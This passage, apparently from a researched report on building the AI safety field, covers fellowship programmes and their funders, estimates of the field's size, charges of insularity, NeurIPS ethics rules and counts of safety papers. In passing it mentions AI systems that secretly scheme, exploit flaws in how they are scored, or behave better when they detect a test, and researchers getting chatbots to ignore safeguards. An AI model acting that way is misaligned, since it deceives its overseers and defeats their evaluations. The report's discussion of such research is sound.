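Surveys are also hard to interpret, because successful alumni may be more likely to answer. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, by the pseudonymous utilistrutil (2024), reported that 46 per cent of alumni from the first four rounds had replied to a survey, and that 78 per cent of these were doing alignment work. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. In a later survey of 123 alumni, MATS warned that the volunteers who answered were heavily skewed towards the engaged and successful.

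In that survey, 32 people also said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 named professional connections and 21 named a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only help one good candidate get a job ahead of another. In that case, the field gains only the difference between what the two candidates would contribute.

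BlueDot has tried more seriously to separate its own effect from other causes. In January 2024 it followed up the 342 people it had accepted for its 2022 alignment course, which cost £440 per person, by checking their public profiles and surveying them. Only 18 had been working on AI safety when they applied, but 123 were doing so roughly full time two years later. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already said they wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them get there sooner or do better work. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. A generous count that credits the course with all 105 puts the cost at about £1,400 per newcomer. If the course made the difference only for those 20, the cost was about £7,500 each, which is still very cheap.

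However, the release of ChatGPT and the creation of many new safety jobs during those two years might have drawn in some of the 20 anyway. BlueDot turned down 108 of its 450 applicants and could have looked up their careers in the same way. The comparison would have been imperfect, since BlueDot presumably rejected the weaker applicants, but finding many of them working in AI safety would have cast doubt on its estimate.

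MATS could better estimate its effect by comparing applicants who received offers with those on its waiting list. In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 people and put another 63 on the list, and its own research suggests that luck partly determines which applicants near the cutoff receive offers. If 75 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second were working in AI safety two years later, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. One round would therefore be barely enough to detect an effect of that size, but combining several rounds could give a useful estimate. The comparison would still understate the effect of fellowships in general if many people on the waiting list joined similar programmes.

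### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder at several stages of the route. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Details of the grants below come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants, its page on support for MATS, Good Ventures' list of grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks", a copy of the funder's record in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, and Kairos's announcement.

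| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Sixth and seventh rounds | $3,382,029 |
| MATS | Research costs, winter 2024–25 | $2,321,550 |
| ARENA | Technical programme, January 2025 | £845,790 |
| BlueDot Impact | General support, June 2025 | $25,649,888 |
| Kairos | Two years of funding, 2026 | $50 million |

BlueDot says it raised $25 million in 2025, so this grant seems to account for nearly all of it. Kairos and BlueDot are also using their money to help start other organisations, which extends the same donor's influence. Transformer, which criticises the concentration of funding, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

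Funding from other private donors is growing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by the following June. But many of these donors have links to effective altruism and read the same analyses, so their decisions may not be very independent.

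Relying on a few donors is also a financial risk. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to AI safety through the FTX Future Fund, which funded people and organisations across the field. His exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. The community survived, partly because it had another large donor.

Governments have begun to contribute. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for research, offering up to £1 million per project. It invited proposals in subjects such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. A professor can run a research group on £1 million, which is far more than the average Future of Life Institute grant of 2015. Unlike the fellowships, the project gives established academics a reason to change direction without leaving their universities. The funding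 isn't purely public, because Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business were among the partners.

### How large the field has become

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. He listed the organisations in the field and added up his estimates of how many full-time staff each had working on safety. His estimate for 2022 was about 400, so the field had grown by around 40 per cent a year. Such a count depends on which organisations are included, and it easily misses university researchers who work on robustness or fairness in ordinary departments.

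BlueDot Impact gives higher figures than McAleese without explaining how it counted. Its *Startup studio* says that about 2,000 people work full time on AI safety. In a later interview on BlueDot's blog, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, spoke of "two to three thousand people" trying to make AI go well. His broader description may account for part of the gap.

BlueDot believes the AI safety field needs 100,000 people by 2030. To get there from 2,500 in 2026, it would have to multiply two and a half times every year. Fellowships will not add people that quickly, but persuading existing machine learning researchers to change what they work on might, which is one argument for redirecting machine learning as a whole.

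A single programme also has considerable influence in a small field. In an earlier announcement, MATS gave its total as 446 fellows. If 75 per cent of them stayed in the field, they would make up 11 to 17 per cent of it, based on BlueDot's figures.

### The charge of insularity

Ahmed and colleagues, whose 2024 study of the community appeared at the beginning, wanted to explain how a small group had come to shape public debate about AI. They treated AI safety as an epistemic culture, a term from the sociology of science for the practices by which a group produces and accepts knowledge. They examined the community's own institutions and publications, and identified four mechanisms that sustain it:

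- Online forums and career advice give newcomers reading, contacts and a plan.
- Forecasts of AI progress give them a shared sense of how urgent the problem is.
- Research papers turn the community's moral concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions the community has chosen.

The mechanisms strengthen one another. A student might read a forum post forecasting that powerful AI is near, ask a career adviser what to do, and join a fellowship, where she writes a paper for the same forum. Even if nobody deceives her, she may never meet a knowledgeable person who thinks the forecast is wrong.

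Deep learning researchers also had their own meetings and conference, and they turned out to be right. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in detail and left out neighbouring ones such as AI ethics, so their study does not establish that AI safety is more closed than other young fields. It does identify how a mistaken assumption could spread from recruitment to research to policy.

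David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish at machine learning conferences. Transformer reports that in 2023 they usually gave one of three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write a machine learning paper, or they were busy and nobody wanted to do it. A training programme can easily fix the second problem. The first is more worrying, because researchers who give that reason assume that people outside their group have nothing useful to add.

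Academics had given AI safety researchers some reason to stay away. Krueger says that until quite recently most of his colleagues dismissed alignment as very fringe. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the history of mechanistic interpretability, compares academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Conferences are also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest take about three months to publish a paper, and a researcher who expects human-level AI within two years may resent spending that time on writing.

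The complaint about hostility had more merit in 2015 than it does now. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and academics who once avoided it now supervise work on it. The complaint about speed does not justify skipping review, because researchers can post a paper online immediately and submit it to a conference the same week, as most people in machine learning do. But the AI safety community has its own barriers. People who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, its more selective discussion site, must earn the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally.

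Insularity matters most if it lets errors survive, as it did when interpretability researchers repeated mistakes that language researchers had already learned to avoid. Transformer also cites a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The paper argues that researchers in both cases who hoped or feared that a behaviour existed were inclined to see it. It adds that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the work on scheming.

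*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* made a first measurement by checking ten alignment papers, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and one person did all the coding. The test is also unfair in one respect, because nobody can replicate a result before it appears. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations seriously.

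### Why disagreement can improve a forecast

The researcher who had planned training pipelines worries that they produce people who think alike, and cites Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem. Suppose n people estimate a quantity whose true value is t. Person i guesses x_i, and the average guess is x̄. Then

$$(\bar{x} - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

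The left side is the group's squared error. The first term on the right is the average squared error of its members, and the second measures how much they disagree.

Imagine two groups of four people who forecast how many years it will take for AI to reach some milestone, when the answer is ten:

| | Guesses | Average individual error (squared) | Disagreement | Group's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
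| Like-minded group | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 26 | 1 | 5 years |
| Mixed group | 4, 6, 14, 16 | 26 | 26 | 10 years |

Individuals in both groups are equally inaccurate, but the mixed group's errors cancel out. A field whose members all learned from the same course and forum loses this advantage, and its members may mistake their agreement for evidence that they are right.

The theorem holds for any set of numbers, so it does not guarantee that recruiting outsiders will help. If they know much less, they may raise the average individual error by more than they raise disagreement. The theorem also applies only to estimates that can be averaged, not to research agendas such as interpretability and assistance games. The more practical lesson is to fund several agendas at once, which is difficult if a programme lets the available mentors choose its topics.

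MATS and ARENA both delegate to some extent. ARENA's main weeks cover interpretability, reinforcement learning (including RLHF) and the evaluation of language models, but none is devoted to assistance games. Like students of Russell's textbook, ARENA's participants absorb an approach by working through its exercises. Many will become useful researchers, but they will mostly extend existing agendas. The critic thinks that organisers should spend time doing unfamiliar research themselves before deciding where to send other people.

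### Whether training is too slow

If powerful AI is only a few years away, money spent on beginners may produce researchers too late. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years before they made a difference, and it considered changing its strategy because of this concern. It now estimates five to nine months.

The revision matters a lot if time is short. If AI systems become dangerous in three years, someone who needs two years of preparation can contribute for one year, while someone who needs seven months can contribute for almost two and a half. If the danger is ten years away, the same two people can contribute for eight years and a little over nine, so preparation time hardly affects the decision.

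Kairos's estimate applies only to a select group, such as roughly the top tenth of people in SPAR. Kairos thinks the change is mainly because people feel more urgency and move into full-time work sooner, sometimes by dropping out of university or leaving a well-paid job. They may be starting earlier without learning any faster, and starting a safety job does not necessarily mean they have produced anything useful. Kairos published the estimate while announcing its $50 million grant and recruiting staff, so it has an interest in the answer. Its firmest result, which is more modest, is that it identified about 80 people who had gone from its programmes into full-time jobs at what it regards as core safety organisations.

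Training programmes probably take up an acceptable amount of experienced researchers' time. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. If a mentor gives each fellow half a day a week, a twelve-week fellowship takes six working days of the mentor's time per fellow, and a good fellow can make up for that within months.

The slow influence of training programmes is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to change the field's objectives. A fellowship graduate may join an AI company within a year, but more senior people decide how the company trains its models. Training programmes can staff an agenda quickly once those people support it, but a twelve-week fellowship is poorly suited to persuading them.

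### Whether automated researchers will replace trainees

AI systems that can do safety research might make new human researchers unnecessary. How far this goes depends on how much of the work still needs a person. If AI can do a share p of the work, and does it s times as fast, then a project finishes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI can do 80 per cent of a project ten times as fast as people can, the project finishes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI took no time at all, the project could finish at most five times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining 20 per cent. As long as people are needed for part of the work, those who can do that part become more valuable, while those who can do only the automated part become less valuable.

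Much of what the programmes teach and select for is the part of research that is easiest to automate. ARENA's participants practise writing algorithms that a language model can already write, and technical ability makes up 35 per cent of MATS's score for experimental research. These skills still help people notice errors in code written by an AI system. But beginners have traditionally learned judgement by doing routine work for an experienced researcher, and mentors may have less reason to give them that work if a machine can do it overnight.

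Kairos has already changed its priorities, although for a different reason. In April 2026 it argued that the field was short of generalists, people who can start and run projects, more than it was short of researchers. MATS has since added a track for founders and field-builders. The critic of training pipelines sees a danger in this, because if everyone recruits or organises, nobody is left to do the research. That objection would be weaker if machines could do good research.

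Whether automated research is good depends on what the machines are trying to improve. A system developing sparse autoencoders in 2023 could have raised their scores for months without discovering, as Smith and colleagues did, that a simpler method was more useful. Models that exploit flaws in how they are scored would make the problem worse, because people would have to check whether improved scores were genuine, adding many more results to check in a field that rarely checks them independently.

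## Changing conference rules

Training programmes mostly reach people who already want to work on safety, but a conference rule reaches everyone who submits a paper, including senior researchers whom a twelve-week fellowship is unlikely to persuade. Reformers have tried to change what the main machine learning conferences ask of authors, and some have founded conferences with their own standards.

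### What influential papers present as valuable

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied what researchers claim is good about their own work. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled every sentence that presented some property of the research as desirable, more than 3,500 in total. For example, they labelled a claim that a method outperforms earlier ones as performance.

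| Value | Share of papers that present it as desirable |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

The group also graded how each paper justified its subject. Sixty-eight per cent mentioned no need outside the research community, and only 4 per cent carefully explained how the work would meet one. One paper discussed possible harm and another mentioned it in passing. The 98 that did not mention harm included papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and generating video.

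Two people independently labelled 40 per cent of the papers. The usual measure of their agreement is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is how often they agreed and p_e is how often they would have agreed by chance. On the values, they agreed 87 per cent of the time, but a version of κ came to only 0.45. Most values are absent from most papers, so two people who usually answer "absent" will often agree by luck. On possible harm, κ was 0.79, so the most striking result is also one of the more reliable.

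Although 84 per cent of the papers praised efficiency, only 15 per cent valued needing few resources. Authors mostly wanted efficient methods so that they could train larger models. Novelty usually meant a new technique, and Birhane and colleagues argue that researchers get little credit for showing that a popular dataset is harmful or unrealistic. This reinforces the concentration that benchmarks had already produced.

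Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers, so their percentages don't describe ordinary ones. Authors also have few pages and write what they expect reviewers to reward, so their silence about harm is better evidence of what reviewers wanted than of what authors privately thought. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) sorts research values into ten categories for a program to detect, which could make it possible to follow whole fields. However, Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and found that it favoured the values easiest to spot.

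### The case for using reviewers

Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues argued in *It's Time to Do Something* (2021) that reviewers can change what authors write by changing what they reward. They belonged to an academy set up by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and their essay first appeared in 2018, according to Communications of the ACM. They compared computer scientists to doctors who write about a treatment's benefits and ignore its side effects.

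They proposed that reviewers insist that every paper and grant proposal rigorously consider its likely effects on society, bad as well as good. A reviewer could start with the next paper she received, without waiting for a committee. As a first test, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage.

They expected this to change the research itself. For instance, someone designing a website for paid online piecework would have to discuss the very low pay such sites encourage. Ideally, she would then redesign the site to prevent it. She might also argue for extending minimum wage laws to this work, and check that her system would still be useful if workers earned more.

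Hecht and colleagues would still have let a paper be published even if it was likely to do more harm than good. But they wanted a researcher who repeatedly chose such projects to find it harder to get a job, tenure or promotion, as a plagiarist does. They also wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals for such research, because they thought taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them.

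An obvious objection is that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. Hecht and colleagues replied that authors already predict benefits, and that many harms are foreseeable, such as drivers losing their jobs to self-driving vehicles. This reply is convincing for applied research but less so for a theorem about optimisation, which could be used in almost any product. They also expected some authors to paste in standard wording, and considered even that better than saying nothing. That is doubtful, because authors and reviewers who get used to standard wording may come to treat the subject as a formality.

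### One year of impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, covering positive and negative consequences for society. The section didn't count towards the page limit. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains that reviewers had to check whether the section was adequate, but NeurIPS did not reject papers solely because of it.

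Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. The organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. NeurIPS had received more than 9,400 submissions, so the advisers saw about one in 700.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average was 169 words, about one short paragraph. One paper in ten effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable", and this depended heavily on the subject:

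| Subject area | Share opting out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

NeurIPS had told authors of very theoretical work that they could opt out, but three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement anyway, which is mildly encouraging. Still, many authors put little effort into their statements. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed authors about the requirement. As Ashurst and colleagues report, the vast majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Some supporters of the rule said that thinking about the question had been the most valuable part, and 16 per cent of respondents had asked someone else for help.

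Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". This is a crude measure, because a sentence about curing a disease may contain neither. About 38 per cent of the papers had at least one author at a company, and Ashurst and colleagues suspect that some authors avoided discussing risks that threatened their employers' interests. Other researchers closely read a sample of 300 statements and found that the most common concerns were bias (24 per cent), robustness and reliability (21 per cent) and privacy (19 per cent). Ashurst and colleagues do not list loss of human control over AI, Russell's main worry, among their themes.

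### Why a checklist replaced the statement

The next year's programme chairs dropped the separate section. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The chairs had read a survey of authors and listened to the discussion at a workshop on broader impacts at the 2020 conference. Russell helped organise the workshop, and Hecht spoke there about ethical oversight in peer review, according to Partnership on AI's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*.

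The checklist included questions about limitations, code, data and whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and "no" was not in itself a reason for rejection. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harm. This matters because authors have good reason not to admit these problems if they expect reviewers to penalize them for it.

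Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space to discuss harm, but authors could fill it with another experiment instead. The policy also became harder to study, because authors could discuss harm anywhere in the paper and researchers could no longer collect a labelled section from each one.

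Ethics review continued. The ethics reviewers could comment on a paper but not reject it, and the programme chairs reserved the power to reject for extreme cases. ACL, CVPR, ICLR and EMNLP had also taken steps to set ethical expectations, according to a December 2021 NeurIPS blog post.

### Compliance and the choice of subject

Nine out of ten authors complied with NeurIPS's 2020 rule in some form, but this does not show that any of them chose a different project. An author who writes her statement just before the deadline has already done the research. A rule would have to affect her plans for the next paper to change what she studies, and NeurIPS withdrew the 2020 rule after one year.

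The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's contributors had worked mainly on that analysis. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards, and OpenAI went on to build more powerful models. The statement gave readers more information about the risks, but it did not turn the company away from this line of research.

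Ashurst and colleagues could not have detected much redirection even if it had happened. They had only one year of statements, all from accepted papers, so they could not see projects that researchers had abandoned. A conference could learn more by announcing a demanding rule a year in advance for some subject areas and not others, then comparing submissions across the areas. Reviewers would have to give real weight to the answers, or authors would have no reason to plan around them.

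Reforms that help authors may be easier to establish. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) urges the conference to set standards for clear writing, as medical journals did decades ago. It reports that NeurIPS papers with more readable abstracts tend to receive more citations. Clear writing may not cause the extra citations, but authors who think it does will want to follow the standard. They can expect no comparable reward for disclosing that their methods would be useful for surveillance.

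### Separate conferences and special tracks

Researchers who find the main conferences unreceptive can start their own. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) brings together researchers who study how automated systems affect people. Its reviewers can accept a paper because it exposes a harm, even if it introduces no new algorithm. Birhane and colleagues published their criticism of NeurIPS and ICML papers there and won one of two distinguished paper awards (AIhub, *Congratulations to the winners of the FAccT2022 distinguished paper awards!*, 2022). But the researchers they criticised could keep publishing at NeurIPS and ICML without attending FAccT.

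The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds an annual conference for researchers from universities, companies, non-profits and governments. It attracts many more technical safety researchers than FAccT does, so it could bring AI safety and AI ethics together. Interviewees in *Studying People to Study AI* appreciated this aim but thought the balance still favoured safety. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another found the opportunities to connect the two fields superficial.

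AAAI, a large general AI conference, offers a compromise by having a special track for alignment. The track can have reviewers who know the subject, while researchers still present at a conference that their colleagues and employers recognise, which helps doctoral students who need a respected publication. The track makes alignment more respectable, but people who submit to other tracks can ignore it, as they can ignore the position papers at NeurIPS.

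A separate conference can set high standards because everyone who submits has chosen to accept them. NeurIPS reaches far more people, many of whom don't share the reformers' goals but whose cooperation its organisers need. The 2020 rule was therefore weak from the start, and the chairs made it more flexible when authors asked. The Asilomar organisers faced a similar constraint when they kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

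Separate conferences can eventually become central. Deep learning researchers founded ICLR in 2013, and by the time of Birhane and colleagues' study it ranked with NeurIPS and ICML as one of the three most-cited AI conferences. But deep learning had just won a contest that the rest of the field cared about, with AlexNet, so other researchers wanted to join. To join FAccT or IASEAI, researchers have to care about different results, and neither conference has an equivalent of AlexNet to attract those who don't.

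### A code for safety research

Safety researchers have also begun to propose rules for their own work. Keivan Navaie argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety researchers need different standards of evidence because they often have to show that something will not happen. Most machine learning researchers report average performance, and by that measure a model that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time looks excellent. But a safety researcher most needs to know about the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases if they could include a catastrophe.

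Such evidence is expensive even under ideal conditions. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each independent test. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below a given level, a researcher needs enough passes in a row to make this probability 5 per cent at that level:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

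She would need about 3,000 passes to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, and about three million to rule out one in a million. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is untrue if the model can detect a test and behave better during it.

Navaie therefore proposes a code with eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Assessors would rate a paper on each principle using three levels. A four-step scale of disclosure would let authors withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details from the public. The code is meant to leave a record that outsiders can check and challenge, and Navaie does not claim that following it would make an AI system safe. Rules for clinical trials similarly make claims about a medicine easier to contest without removing every risk.

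In a trial on eight published papers, assessors applied the principles fairly consistently (agreement of κ = 0.79). The trial does not show that research following the code would be more accurate. Navaie's pilot study of ten other papers, which found no independent checks, also found that only four reported worst-case results or results under attack, and that one met the standard for transparency. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

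The code would probably have to become a condition of publication or funding, because a team that waits for an outside audit will publish later than a rival that doesn't. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem. A researcher who spends three months repeating another group's experiment also has little new to offer a conference, so independent verification will remain rare unless conferences accept such work or funders pay for it.

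### Why studies of people remain rare

AI safety is meant to protect people, but its researchers seldom study them. They more often use benchmarks or have language models imitate human reactions. RLHF involves people, but mainly as a source of training data. Research on explainable AI suggests why this is risky. Developers assumed that explaining a system's decisions would help people work with it, but in later experiments, explanations sometimes made people rely too much on the system and make worse decisions.

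For *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers in 2026 and interviewed 17. In every discipline with enough respondents to compare, people valued research with human participants more than they practised it. They rated how much various obstacles had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly):

| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
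| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

One interviewee had abandoned a study of how people's brains respond to AI because it would have cost $300,000 and a major grant had fallen through. Another estimated that a paper based only on computing costs less than $1,000. This second researcher had a colleague who was running a large study of people and wanted to go back to benchmarks because they give a good result in a few months.

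Some interviewees also doubted the evidence, describing existing experiments as badly controlled and pointing out that companies update models faster than anyone can test them on people. Others thought that technical researchers were prejudiced against interviews and other qualitative methods. One woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research". A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks was working on social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. This was the opposite of what happened with the impact statements, because the student had changed subject and only appeared to comply.

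Respondents gave publication and career concerns low ratings, which suggests that conference rules are not the main obstacle. However, Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through IASEAI, whose participants may worry less about what NeurIPS reviewers think. A conference that simply required human participants might encourage what the group calls "human-washing", in which authors add a token study to make their work look valid. Grants for careful studies would more directly address the shortages of time and money that respondents ranked highest.

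## What the count of accepted papers shows

People wrote open letters, drew up lists of problems, ran training programmes and rewrote conference rules to change what researchers work on. If they succeeded, the topics of published papers should have changed. The most detailed count is Silva and Oduro's study of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, which also supplied the earlier figures on interpretability.

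### From one paper in 200 to one in 16

Language models sorted the papers by title and abstract in two stages. One model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation of ordinary systems, or everything else. It put borderline papers in safety or ethics. A second model then scored the 8,374 safety and ethics papers on how central that concern was to each, from 1 (a side note) to 3 (the main goal). Silva and Oduro dropped every paper that scored 1, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

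*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS but continues into 2026:

| Year | Safety papers at ten conferences | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | – | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS |

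The number of safety papers at the ten conferences rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. The conferences almost tripled in size over the same period, so safety's share of papers rose thirteenfold. Ethics papers grew roughly in step with the conferences, from 318 to 1,213, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. About 97 per cent of the safety papers appeared at general machine learning and language conferences, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences in the sample. This is strong evidence that safety has become a respectable research topic. A doctoral student can now publish on it in the same places as colleagues in computer vision.

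### What the safety papers study

Three subjects make up 72 per cent of the safety papers:

| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 4.2% |
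| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Other | 81 | 3.7% |

Agent foundations, the theory of rational agents, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. Its share fell because the rest of safety research grew, while researchers kept publishing on agent foundations at the same modest rate, with about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025.

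No category in the table corresponds to Russell's aim of changing the objectives that AI research assumes. The closest are scalable oversight and alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as people want. Together they contain 511 papers, or 23 per cent of safety papers and 0.7 per cent of all papers. The LessWrong count has 621 papers in the same two categories, or 1.1 per cent of the 55,794 it covers.

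Even 0.7 per cent is probably an overestimate. Silva and Oduro place alignment training in a group called "Capability Control & Unlearning", so the category may include work on making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Much of the rest is likely to be RLHF and similar methods, which learn an objective from people and then optimise it in the usual way. The count may also miss relevant papers, since one like *AssistanceZero*, about an assistant that helps to build houses, could easily be classified as general machine learning. Scalable oversight on its own accounts for about one paper in 600.

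### How much the total depends on the sorting

Silva and Oduro had a model from a different developer repeat the work on a sample. The two models agreed for 98 per cent of papers on whether to keep them at the first stage. They agreed for 85 per cent on whether the concern was central enough. Because most papers pass this second test, about 72 per cent agreement would be expected by chance, and κ was only 0.46. A statistic less sensitive to this imbalance was 0.79.

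The weakness of this test affects how much the share appears to have grown. Silva and Oduro report that the share of papers passing the first stage followed the same shape as the final share, and was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher each year. They take this as reassurance that the trend is real, and it does support the rise in percentage points. But adding 1.5 points to both ends turns a rise from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent into one from 2 to 7.9 per cent, which is about a fourfold increase instead of a thirteenfold one. The thirteenfold figure depends on the least reliable judgement in the study.

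One of the two authors labelled the 131 cases on which the two models disagreed, and agreed with the study's labels in 73 per cent of them. On the test of centrality, the author agreed in 29 of 34 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, and because only one person labelled the disputed cases, it is unknown whether another reader would have decided differently.

The definition of safety may also have produced some of the growth. It classes attacks on vision systems as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. A researcher who fooled image classifiers in 2021 and got chatbots to ignore their safeguards in 2024 would have moved from one class to the other, though she was still looking for inputs that make a model misbehave. Many people may have become safety researchers in this way as the whole field took up language models.

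The LessWrong count shows the same trend but is not fully independent of Silva and Oduro's, because its four classes are nearly the same and its classifier comes from the same family of models. The two counts disagree about the largest subject. Silva and Oduro find that more than half of the safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models, whereas adversarial robustness is the largest subject from 2020 to 2022 in the LessWrong count. The ranking is where the counts could most easily differ, since with only a few dozen papers a year, a handful of borderline decisions can change it.

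Neither count includes workshop papers, preprints, blog posts or companies' internal research. Some organisations also withhold research. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), an earlier attempt to measure the field, mentions that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research for security reasons. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* adds that technology companies would describe safety as built into their ordinary work. A company could change its models' training objectives without the change appearing in conference proceedings, so the counts are a poor guide to what the largest developers do.

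### Wider definitions

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used a broader definition in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers, split almost evenly between the two fields. The combined annual count rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. It fell to 1,275 in 2025 only because the NeurIPS and ICML proceedings were not yet available.

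Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers with their own. They agreed with 81 per cent of the ethics labels but only 27 per cent of the 1,882 safety labels. They classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller had counted robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, uses a still wider definition and covers research far beyond the main conferences. ETO wrote its own definition because, according to its *How we define AI safety tools*, no journal or database provided an accepted one. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which Silva and Oduro treat as ethics. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that about 45,000 safety articles came out between 2018 and 2023,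 roughly 2 per cent of all AI research.

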